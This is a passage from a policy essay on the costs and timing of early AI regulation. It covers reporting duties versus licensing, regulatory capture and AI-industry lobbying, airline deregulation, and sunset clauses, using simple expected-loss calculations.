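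Finally, few rules are wholly necessary or unnecessary. In the illustration, a partial revision like Colorado's would remove some of *c* without ending the rule. Since legislators can agree on such revisions more easily than on repeals, early mistakes are probably easier to correct than the low success rate of repeals suggests.

### Reporting duties and licences

Much of the disagreement over early regulation is about what kind of rule people mean. Winter and Bullock agree with Dickinson and Frazier that regulatory regimes are hard to change and that governments are bad at predicting technology. Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now, but they want governments to start collecting information immediately, through reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and tests of advanced models, because an agency needs years to recruit experts and learn to handle sensitive data. A government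 that starts only once the danger is obvious may act too late or too harshly.

A reporting requirement costs companies very little compared with a licensing requirement. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but the total cost would still be small for companies of that size.

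A cheap rule can be worthwhile even if nobody ever repeals it. Return to the earlier example, in which the harm has a 20% chance of being real, does $4 billion of damage a year, and has no risk of catastrophe attached. Waiting has an expected loss of $4 billion if *a* is 0.6. If regular reports made the government better informed and raised *a* to 0.8, the expected loss would fall to:

0.2 × $4 billion × (1 + 0.2 × 10) = $2.4 billion

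A reporting duty that cost $10 million a year would cost $110 million over the eleven years. To pay for itself, it would need to raise *a* by less than two percentage points.

The benefit depends on someone using the reports. Dickinson and Frazier object that governments often require audits and disclosures without paying for the expertise to evaluate them, which creates only an appearance of oversight. In that case *a* would not rise, and the duty would be a small permanent waste. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the investor Tewari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. When AI is improving quickly, a company has more reason to delay a large installation that may soon be out of date. A cheap trial can still be worthwhile, but only if the company learns enough from it to justify the cost.

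Winter and Bullock go too far in saying that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on this kind of preparation. They treat the cost to taxpayers as trivial compared with the stakes, but the same money could pay for other protection, and a large new agency may survive even if advanced AI proves less dangerous than they fear. They could argue for modest reporting duties without making such a strong claim.

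A licensing regime is much harder to justify on uncertain evidence. Companies have to spend money before they can sell anything, and they can't recover it if the government later drops the requirement. Products that never get a licence also produce no evidence that they would have been safe. In terms of the illustration, *c* is high and *r* is probably low, so the expected damage has to be much greater to justify licensing.

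But a licence can stop a dangerous model before its release, while a report may only inform the government about it. If nobody could recall the model afterwards, better information would not be enough. Winter and Bullock accept that governments may eventually need stronger powers, and a licensing bill would then have to get past every veto point in the legislature, perhaps during an emergency. One of their suggestions is for the legislature to pass a conditional rule now that takes effect only after a particular event, such as a model showing a specific dangerous ability in a test. This would avoid the delay of a second vote, but legislators would have to choose the right event in advance, with the same limited knowledge that makes early regulation risky.

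## How established firms change the comparison

Lobbying by established firms can make a government less likely to repeal an unnecessary rule that protects them, or to adopt a necessary one that would cost them money. Critics of early AI regulation usually warn that firms will defend unnecessary rules, but AI companies have so far spent most of their lobbying effort on opposing or weakening rules.

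### Why a company might want to be regulated

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit, rather than to protect the public. A government can help an industry by giving it cash, limiting new competitors, acting against substitute products, or fixing prices. Cash attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. Limits on entry keep the benefit with the existing firms, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such limits.

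A small group of producers can organise more easily than the far more numerous consumers, as ProMarket (2021) explains in an account of Stigler's influence. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $1 a year and gives ten companies $10 million each. Few people will write to a legislator over a dollar, but each company can afford several lobbyists.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore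 compete with the train.

Regulation can favor small firms over large ones. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler argued that small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them.

### How a fixed cost can protect a large firm

A rule that doesn't mention entry can also limit it, if complying costs every firm about the same amount. In a hypothetical market, one large firm and ten small ones all earn a profit of 10% of sales. A new testing rule costs each firm $2 million a year.

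| | Large firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Profit without the rule | $100 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the rule | $2 million | $2 million |
| Profit with the rule and the same customers | $98 million | −$1 million |

The rule takes 0.2% of the large firm's sales and 20% of each small firm's. If the small firms close and the large one wins all their customers, its profit becomes:

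10% × $1.1 billion − $2 million = $108 million

The large firm now earns $8 million a year more than it did without the rule. If repeal would bring the small firms back, the large firm would pay up to that amount each year to prevent it. But the large firm benefits from the rule only if it wins more than $20 million of the $100 million in sales that the small firms leave behind. If so many of their customers stop buying the product that it wins less than $20 million, the rule costs the large firm money too, and it has a reason to support repeal.

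A rule that favours large firms may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's later point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones. Few people would abolish drug testing to help the small companies. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but led many smaller banks to leave the market.

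### A stricter test of capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from those of the public. In the example, the large firm's gain doesn't show that it captured anyone, since legislators might have passed the testing rule to protect customers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists often treat a benefit or a motive as proof. They would require three things:

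- an account of what the public interest required, specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that and toward the industry's interest
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

One case Carpenter and Moss examine is a US workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that the large firms no longer wanted to change the standard once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that it could also have lasted because of inertia, the many veto points in American government, or public support.

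In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The wise course, Olney wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". The letter shows how an incumbent might come to prefer keeping an agency to abolishing it, but Olney was only predicting what the commission would do.

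Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, firms reduce the value of a rule, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. Only strong capture justifies removing a rule. Capture can also be "corrosive", meaning that firms weaken rules or their enforcement instead of using them against rivals. Carpenter and Moss think this has been the more common worry in recent decades.

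The test is hard to meet because companies rarely record an intention to harm the public, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. A legislator deciding whether to pass a rule can't wait for that much proof, but can at least ask who would gain from the rule and whether they helped write it.

### Evidence from European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, is the best-studied recent example of a broad technology law that may favour large firms. It limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

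Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring audiences. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which of these vendors each site connected to. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the number of connections had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the large vendors, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17% overall and by 25.3% in advertising.

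By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. This reversal is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and there was no good comparison group of sites unaffected by it. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

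*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) also supports the short-term result. The study followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before enforcement to six months after. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew.

The evidence on profits is weaker. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared 276,638 companies outside the EU according to how much their industries sold to European consumers. Profits fell by about 2.1% at the more exposed technology companies, while sales did not change, which suggests that compliance costs were the cause. The effect faded after about a year. Small companies did worse when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, but not when they used sales. They urge caution because their data contain too few small companies.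 The estimates also changed a good deal from a 2022 draft of the paper, which reported an 8% fall in profits across all industries.

GDPR compliance tends to cost larger firms more. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites surveys in which the cost typically ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies to $70 million for large ones. At about 41 times the cost, the burden relative to size is lighter for a large company only if the company is more than 41 times as large. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the law raised the cost of data by 20% but total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.5%.

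*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of this literature, concludes that the GDPR hurt competition and did more harm to smaller firms, but also finds some real improvements in privacy. None of this amounts to capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Google gained market share from a law that large technology companies had lobbied to weaken. However, a company that opposed a law can later benefit from it, and may then have less reason to support repeal.

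### What AI companies have lobbied for

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI rules risk regulatory capture, because lawmakers who know little about the technology depend on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator but doubts this part of the argument, since technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It sees a greater risk of capture by professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers. The ban may protect patients, but it also protects therapists from competition, which gives them a lasting reason to defend it.

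For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by defining which risks matter | 15 |
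| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense because the cost of training a model, which could reach a billion dollars, already keeps most rivals out. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The experts gave these opinions in early 2024, when there was little regulation for companies to capture.

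The companies' later behaviour mostly fits the experts' fears. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI and Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in July 2025.

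Anthropic, by contrast, opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and endorsed California's SB 53. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear. SB 53 does suit Anthropic in one way, because it makes large rivals publish safety plans, as Anthropic already did. But the law's revenue threshold spares start-ups from the strictest duties, so it does little to keep them out. Anyone alleging capture would also have to show that the public would be better off without the law.

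OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their federal lobbying spending from less than $300,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though that total covers lobbying on all subjects. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta put about $65 million into its own funds for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

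Companies also take advantage of competition between governments. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government enforces its rules or tolerates the evasion, and companies may then leave the market. The threat of leaving helps companies at every stage. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the French start-up Mistral sought lighter duties with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister. Governments that wanted a European champion had a reason to consider its request.

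Lancieri and his co-authors overstate one example when they say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and prevented it from enforcing the GDPR. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, then the largest GDPR fine, although only after a board of European regulators told it to. Their general point is still plausible. A government that fears losing investment is less likely to adopt a strict rule and more likely to repeal one.

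### When influence favours acting early

The earlier illustration can show how lobbying changes the choice between regulating early and waiting. The table keeps the 20% chance of harm and the ten-year period but varies the chances of repealing an unnecessary rule (*r*) and adopting a necessary one (*a*). It shows how large the yearly damage (*d*) must be, as a multiple of the rule's yearly cost (*c*), to justify early regulation. The values of *r* and *a* are again invented.

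| What companies do | *r* | *a* | Regulate early if *d* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4*c* |
| Defend an unnecessary rule | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.7*c* |
| Block a necessary rule | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.8*c* |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4*c* |

Established companies are more likely to defend an early rule if it has a high fixed cost, applies to entrants of every size and keeps out rivals that would otherwise win customers. The rule protects them further if it exempts products already on sale. Requiring every AI developer to obtain a licence could meet all these conditions. A duty that applies only to the richest developers meets hardly any of them, because it raises the incumbents' costs and spares most newcomers.

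Companies are more likely to block a later rule if it would cost all of them money without shutting anyone out, and if they have become rich before the government acts. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes what amounts to a political version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a growing industry gains money, employees and public sympathy before policymakers know which rule they need. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor in the 2024 US elections.

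Callander adds that the first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political influence. They can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, so later companies have a reason to copy it instead of trying something new. An early standard could therefore lock in one kind of AI even if nobody intended it to.

Callander proposes two remedies. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes powerful, or it could separate the richest parts of the industry from those with the most jobs and public support. Callander acknowledges that the industry could capture the agency. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurement of how fast political power grows. Congress regulated American carmakers in 1966 even though they were among the richest companies in the world.

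The risk that companies will lobby to keep a rule is therefore a stronger argument against early licensing than against early duties on the largest developers. Those developers have little reason to keep such duties in place and a strong reason to prevent them, so waiting mainly gives them time to organise opposition. Companies could also use a weak national law that displaces state laws to block stricter rules, and would then defend it against repeal.

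### The airlines that lost their protection

US airline regulation looks like the kind of rule one would expect to be permanent. From 1938 a federal agency, soon named the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler noted that by 1971 it had not allowed any new major carrier to start. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their test of capture, but even here they find it hard to prove that airlines caused the policy.

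Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation when Congress took it up in the 1970s, but Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act by large majorities in October 1978. The act phased out federal control of domestic routes and fares and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board on 1 January 1985. The Department of Transportation took over some of the board's duties, such as awarding international routes, and federal safety certification continued.

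The protection was worth less to the airlines than it appeared. They could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, which left their planes little more than half full and used up much of the profit from high fares. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that deregulation benefited travellers by about $6 billion a year in 1977 prices and raised airline profits by about $2.5 billion. Airlines could also move their planes to other routes, so they had less money tied to the old system than a company with a factory built around a rule.

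The airlines were also divided. United, the largest carrier, supported deregulation because the Civil Aeronautics Board had given most new routes to its smaller competitors. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the board, and Kahn began to approve discount fares and new entrants without waiting for Congress to pass a deregulation bill. Defeating the bill would no longer have restored the old protection, so airlines had less reason to fight it.

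The public could see what regulation cost. The board did not regulate flights within a single state, and in the mid-1970s the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost as little as $18.75, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 that publicised such comparisons when voters were angry about rising prices.

Divided incumbents and modest profits can't be the whole explanation. Trucking companies and their main union were far more united, and their scarce federal permits were valuable, yet Congress opened that industry to new competitors in 1980. In both industries, reformers had public attention, support from presidents of both parties, and an agency willing to loosen its own rules.

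Even so, the airlines kept their protection for forty years. California's low fares were persuasive because airlines there flew the same planes in the same country under the same safety rules. A nationwide licensing rule for AI would leave no unregulated state for comparison, so reformers would have to rely on evidence from abroad.

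## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless somebody renews it, which means the people who want to keep the policy have to find the votes. Congress set no end date for the airlines' protection, so it lasted until reformers won the votes to remove it, which took forty years.

### How an expiry date changes the default

A sunset clause changes the reversion point, which is the policy that applies if lawmakers can't agree on anything new. A permanent law would stay in force, but a law with a sunset clause ends on its sunset date, and whatever applied before it usually applies again.

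Suppose 50 US senators want to keep an AI licensing law and 50 want to end it, and either side needs 60 votes to pass a bill. If the law is permanent, it stays in force because its opponents are ten votes short of repeal, but if it is about to expire, it lapses because its supporters are ten votes short of renewal. The expiry date decides the outcome whenever the law has between 41 and 59 supporters. With 60 or more, the Senate can renew it, and with 40 or fewer, the Senate could repeal it even if it were permanent.

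Oh (2015) points out in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that expectations about renewal matter as much as renewal itself. A company that is sure Congress will renew a law will plan as if the law were permanent. An expiry date can also help a law pass, because a doubtful legislator may accept a law for five years that they would reject if it were permanent.

The effect depends on what expires.

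| What expires | Who must act to keep it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | The legislature, usually with the president or governor | The duties and powers in it end |
| An agency's rule | The agency | The rule ends, but the agency can write another under the same statute |
| An agency | The legislature | The agency closes, and the laws it enforced may need a new enforcer |
| Nothing, because the law only requires a review | Nobody | Everything continues |

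A duty to review may produce a useful report, but it doesn't change what happens if the legislature does nothing. Texas, for example, reviews some bodies that have no expiry date. According to doc.surf's *Sunset Advisory Commission*, the legislature has to pass a bill to abolish one of them, without the pressure of a deadline.

### When an expiry date changes nothing

A permanent law with a hazard rate of 2% a year lasts 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years on average. Now give the law a five-year term and suppose that lawmakers renew it 90% of the time. Its average life is the length of a term divided by the chance that a renewal fails:

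5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 years

Suppose a law would last 50 years on average if it had no expiry date. If it instead expires every five years unless renewed, and lawmakers renew it 90% of the time, it still lasts 50 years on average. A renewal rate of 80% would halve that to 25 years, and a rate of 95% would double it to 100. The rate could be that high if opponents stopped campaigning for repeal because they expected the law to expire by itself. These figures assume that nobody repeals the law between renewals.

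Governments can also ignore an expiry date or work around it. The US Congress authorises many programmes only until a certain year, then keeps funding them after the authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such spending in 2024. The main American law on export controls expired in 2001, but presidents kept the rules in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

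An expiry date doesn't overcome the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik described either. A temporary reform would let firms find out whether they gain from it. But uncertain firms can foresee that the winners will outvote the losers and renew the reform, so they have the same reason to reject it as they would a permanent one.

### What Congress has done with its deadlines

Temporary laws have a long history. Congress put an end date on the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false attacks on the government, and the act expired in 1801. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that laws with an end date are still a significant part of Congress's business. Gersen considers them well suited to newly recognised risks because lawmakers can decide once with little knowledge and again when they know more. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that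 expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

The Patriot Act gives some support to both. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, though the deadline also led it to add privacy protections, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* recounts. Congress renewed the other two, along with a related power from 2004, six times between 2009 and 2019. Most of those renewals changed only the date. In 2015, however, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress let the powers lapse for a day and then revived them in a law that ended the practice. The three powers lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on a new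 version. Lawmakers used the deadline to correct a mistake mainly when they had new information, which came from Snowden rather than from the review process.

The federal ban on assault weapons shows how much the default can matter. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it, but the Senate did not take up the bill, so the ban stayed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban as part of another bill, but that bill failed, and the House never voted on renewal. The ban expired that September. In both cases, one chamber's vote was not enough to change the default outcome. Without the expiry date, the ban would almost certainly have survived 2004.

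The tax cuts of 2001 had an expiry date for a different reason. Republicans passed them through the Senate's simple-majority budget procedure, which does not allow a bill to increase deficits beyond the period the budget covers, so they set the cuts to end after 2010. The expiry date also made the cuts look cheaper. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes for most households. President Obama opposed the cuts for the highest earners but agreed to extend all of them for two years, and in January 2013 Congress made them permanent for all but the richest taxpayers. As Pierson's account of beneficiaries would predict, the expiry date did little to end the cuts.

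### Texas and its agencies

In 1976 Colorado became the first state to pass a general sunset law, which set expiry dates for its regulatory agencies. By 1983 more than half the states had followed, according to a report that year by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. Several states later suspended or repealed their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

Texas kept its sunset law, which dates from 1977. Most state agencies come up for review every twelve years. A commission recommends whether to keep each one, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021) explains that a closing agency may operate for up to another year.

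The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives the totals since 1977:

| Outcome | Number | Share of 603 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies and programmes abolished | 42 | 7% |
| Abolished, with functions transferred or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Neither | 507 | 84% |

If every review came twelve years after the last, an agency facing these odds would last about 75 years on average, and its functions about 170. These figures are rough, because the legislature gives some agencies shorter terms and some reviews cover only part of an agency's work. Even so, an expiry date seems to be a weak threat. As with federal agencies, functions outlast organisations. In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, but another department now runs the lottery.

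The reviews have done more to change rules than to close agencies. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. In two recent sessions the state dropped 68 kinds of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses. A review in 2018 and 2019 covered alcohol laws that had hardly changed since 1935 and cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. Texas might have made some of these changes anyway, but without a deadline legislators would have been unlikely to take up a subject as dull as the licensing of guard dog trainers. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies last because people lose interest in them, making legislators look at old rules again may be the most useful thing a sunset clause does.

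The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use "must pass" renewal bills to enlarge government. In 2017 the Texas legislature failed to renew the board that licenses the state's doctors, because the bill had become a bargaining chip in a dispute over which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

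### A popular law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. It originally passed with overwhelming support from both parties, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, and had a ten-year term.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. A funding bill revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). After it lapsed again for a few days, another funding bill extended it to September 2026. A third extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

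Hardly anyone in Congress wants the act to end. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it for ten years, and the Trump administration also wants a long renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will support a long renewal only if it includes a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. If the act had been permanent, Paul could have blocked changes to it but could not have caused it to lapse.

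The harm so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. The February extension also applied retroactively to the first lapse. But the deadlines have not brought the act up to date. The February extension changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Daniel would like the act to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

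### Expiry dates on energy rules

On 9 April 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (White House, 2025), that told ten agencies and sub-agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations. Existing rules would expire after a year and new ones after at most five. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, after asking the public about the rule's costs and benefits. According to *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (White House, 2025), any rules the agencies did not extend would be gone by 30 September 2026.

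Three of the agencies applied the order much more narrowly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets, chose 53 outdated, duplicate or little-used regulations to expire on 5 December 2026. One of them had mattered only between 2003 and 2005, as the commission's *Implementation of the Executive Order* (2025) explains, and 17 others dealt with parts of a law that Congress had already repealed. According to *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the change meant little for two common kinds of filing.

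The order exempts permitting systems that Congress has authorised. In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission read this exemption as covering all its standards for licence holders and applicants, and concluded that the "vast majority" of its regulations fell outside the order. It set an expiry date of 8 January 2027 for a collection of mostly unused rules, including hearing procedures that nobody had ever used, but set none for the licensing rules that critics describe as locked in.

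The NRC's list did include one safety rule that people still cared about, a 2009 requirement that companies assess whether a new reactor could withstand the impact of a large airliner. After critical comments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) took the rule off the list in January, then put it back in April with an expiry date of 8 April 2027. The agency considered the assessment an extra precaution whose benefits no longer justified its cost (Nuclear News, *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, 2026).

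The Department of Energy tried to put expiry dates on 21 parts of its regulations but withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after objections, though an identical proposal is still pending. One objection, described in Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), was that rules could expire even if the department never held the promised consultation or announced a decision. An automatic expiry date could let an agency drop a rule by doing nothing, and so avoid the duty to give reasons, which decided the airbag case *State Farm*. A court might respond by demanding good reasons for the expiry date itself.

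### What renewals cost

Each deadline starts another round of lobbying. In February 2026, the national cyber director asked companies to create an "echo chamber" in Congress for a long renewal of the information-sharing act (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law*, 2026). That November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Large firms and trade associations can repeat this lobbying every few years more easily than small firms or the public can.

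Sunset clauses also create uncertainty for investors. The American tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time companies installed between 73% and 93% less new capacity the following year. Congress soon revived the credit, but developers could not rely on that when planning projects. McCarter & English's *New Executive Order Seeks to Sunset Key Energy Regulations* warns that expiry dates on energy rules could similarly discourage investment. This uncertainty can also be useful because, by Coate and Morris's reasoning, a firm that doubts a policy will last will spend less to take advantage of it and have less to defend. With a safety rule, however, the same doubt gives companies a reason to put off buying the equipment they need to comply.

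Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian paternalism, path dependence, and temporary law*, support some temporary laws but list two further drawbacks. People may have to pay to adapt twice, once when the law begins and again when it ends, and temporary laws may be of lower quality.

The most serious drawback of a sunset clause is that it can end a good rule that most lawmakers want to keep. From 2007 the US federal government required chemical plants to protect dangerous materials from terrorists. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul objected in the Senate, and the government's authority to enforce the rules lapsed. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI would want assurance that a safety law could not lapse in this way.

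### Whether an expiry date makes acting early safer

In the earlier illustration, the chance of repealing an unnecessary rule (*r*) was 0.2 and the chance of adopting a necessary one (*a*) was 0.6. With those values, the yearly damage had to exceed 7.2 times the yearly cost of a rule to justify acting early. The figures below keep the same 20% chance of harm and ten-year period.

Suppose the rule expires when the evidence arrives, and this raises *r* to 0.8. The threshold falls to:

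4*c* × (1 + 0.2 × 10) ÷ (1 + 0.4 × 10) = 2.4*c*

But a necessary rule can expire too. If *q* is the chance that this happens and the government never brings the rule back, regulating early has an extra expected loss of *p* × *d* × *q* × *T*. The threshold becomes:

4*c* × (1 + (1 − *r*)*T*) ÷ (1 + (1 − *a*)*T* − *qT*)

| | *r* | *q* | Regulate early if *d* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | 0.2 | 0 | 7.2*c* |
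| Expiry ends most unnecessary rules and no necessary ones | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4*c* |
| It also ends a fifth of the necessary ones | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4*c* |
| It also ends two-fifths of them | 0.8 | 0.4 | 12*c* |
| It rarely ends either kind | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8*c* |

If *r* is 0.8, the expiry date makes early regulation easier to justify only if *q* is below one in three. In the last row, lawmakers renew nearly everything, and the expiry date does slightly more harm than good. Nobody has measured *r* or *q*, but an *r* of 0.8 looks optimistic given the Texas figures, unless nearly all of the agencies Texas kept were worth keeping. The American cases suggest that *q* is not negligible in a legislature where one determined opponent can block a renewal.

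Sunset clauses suit licensing rules better than they suit cheap reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Established firms may come to defend a licensing regime that benefits them, and an expiry date weakens their position because they would have to campaign openly to renew it. An expiry date also makes it easier for firms to end a safety duty they dislike, since they would only have to block its renewal.

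### Expiry dates in AI laws

Utah has already renewed an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire after a year. In 2025 legislators extended it to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure requirement. That is closer to what Gersen hoped for than the repeated extensions of the information-sharing act, though one year gave Utah little time to learn how the law worked.

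At the federal level, expiry dates have appeared mostly in proposals to restrain the states. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would limit preemption to three years and extend the information-sharing act through fiscal year 2035. If Congress were deadlocked when the three years ended, power would return to the states, and companies that want a single national rule would have to find the votes to prevent that.

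China calls its 2023 rules on generative AI "interim measures", but they have no end date. The EU's AI Act has none either, although it requires the European Commission to review the law regularly. But it sets time limits on some of the Commission's powers, including the power to change the compute threshold for general-purpose models. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A deadlock would leave the power in place. This protects it from the kind of lapse that ended the American chemical security programme, but also makes it less likely that anyone will reconsider it.

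## Pilots, sandboxes and rules with scheduled revision

An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a rule but gives them no evidence of whether it worked. Experimental regulation is meant to provide that evidence. A government applies a rule for a limited time or to a limited group to learn its effects before using it more widely.

### Designing a rule as a test

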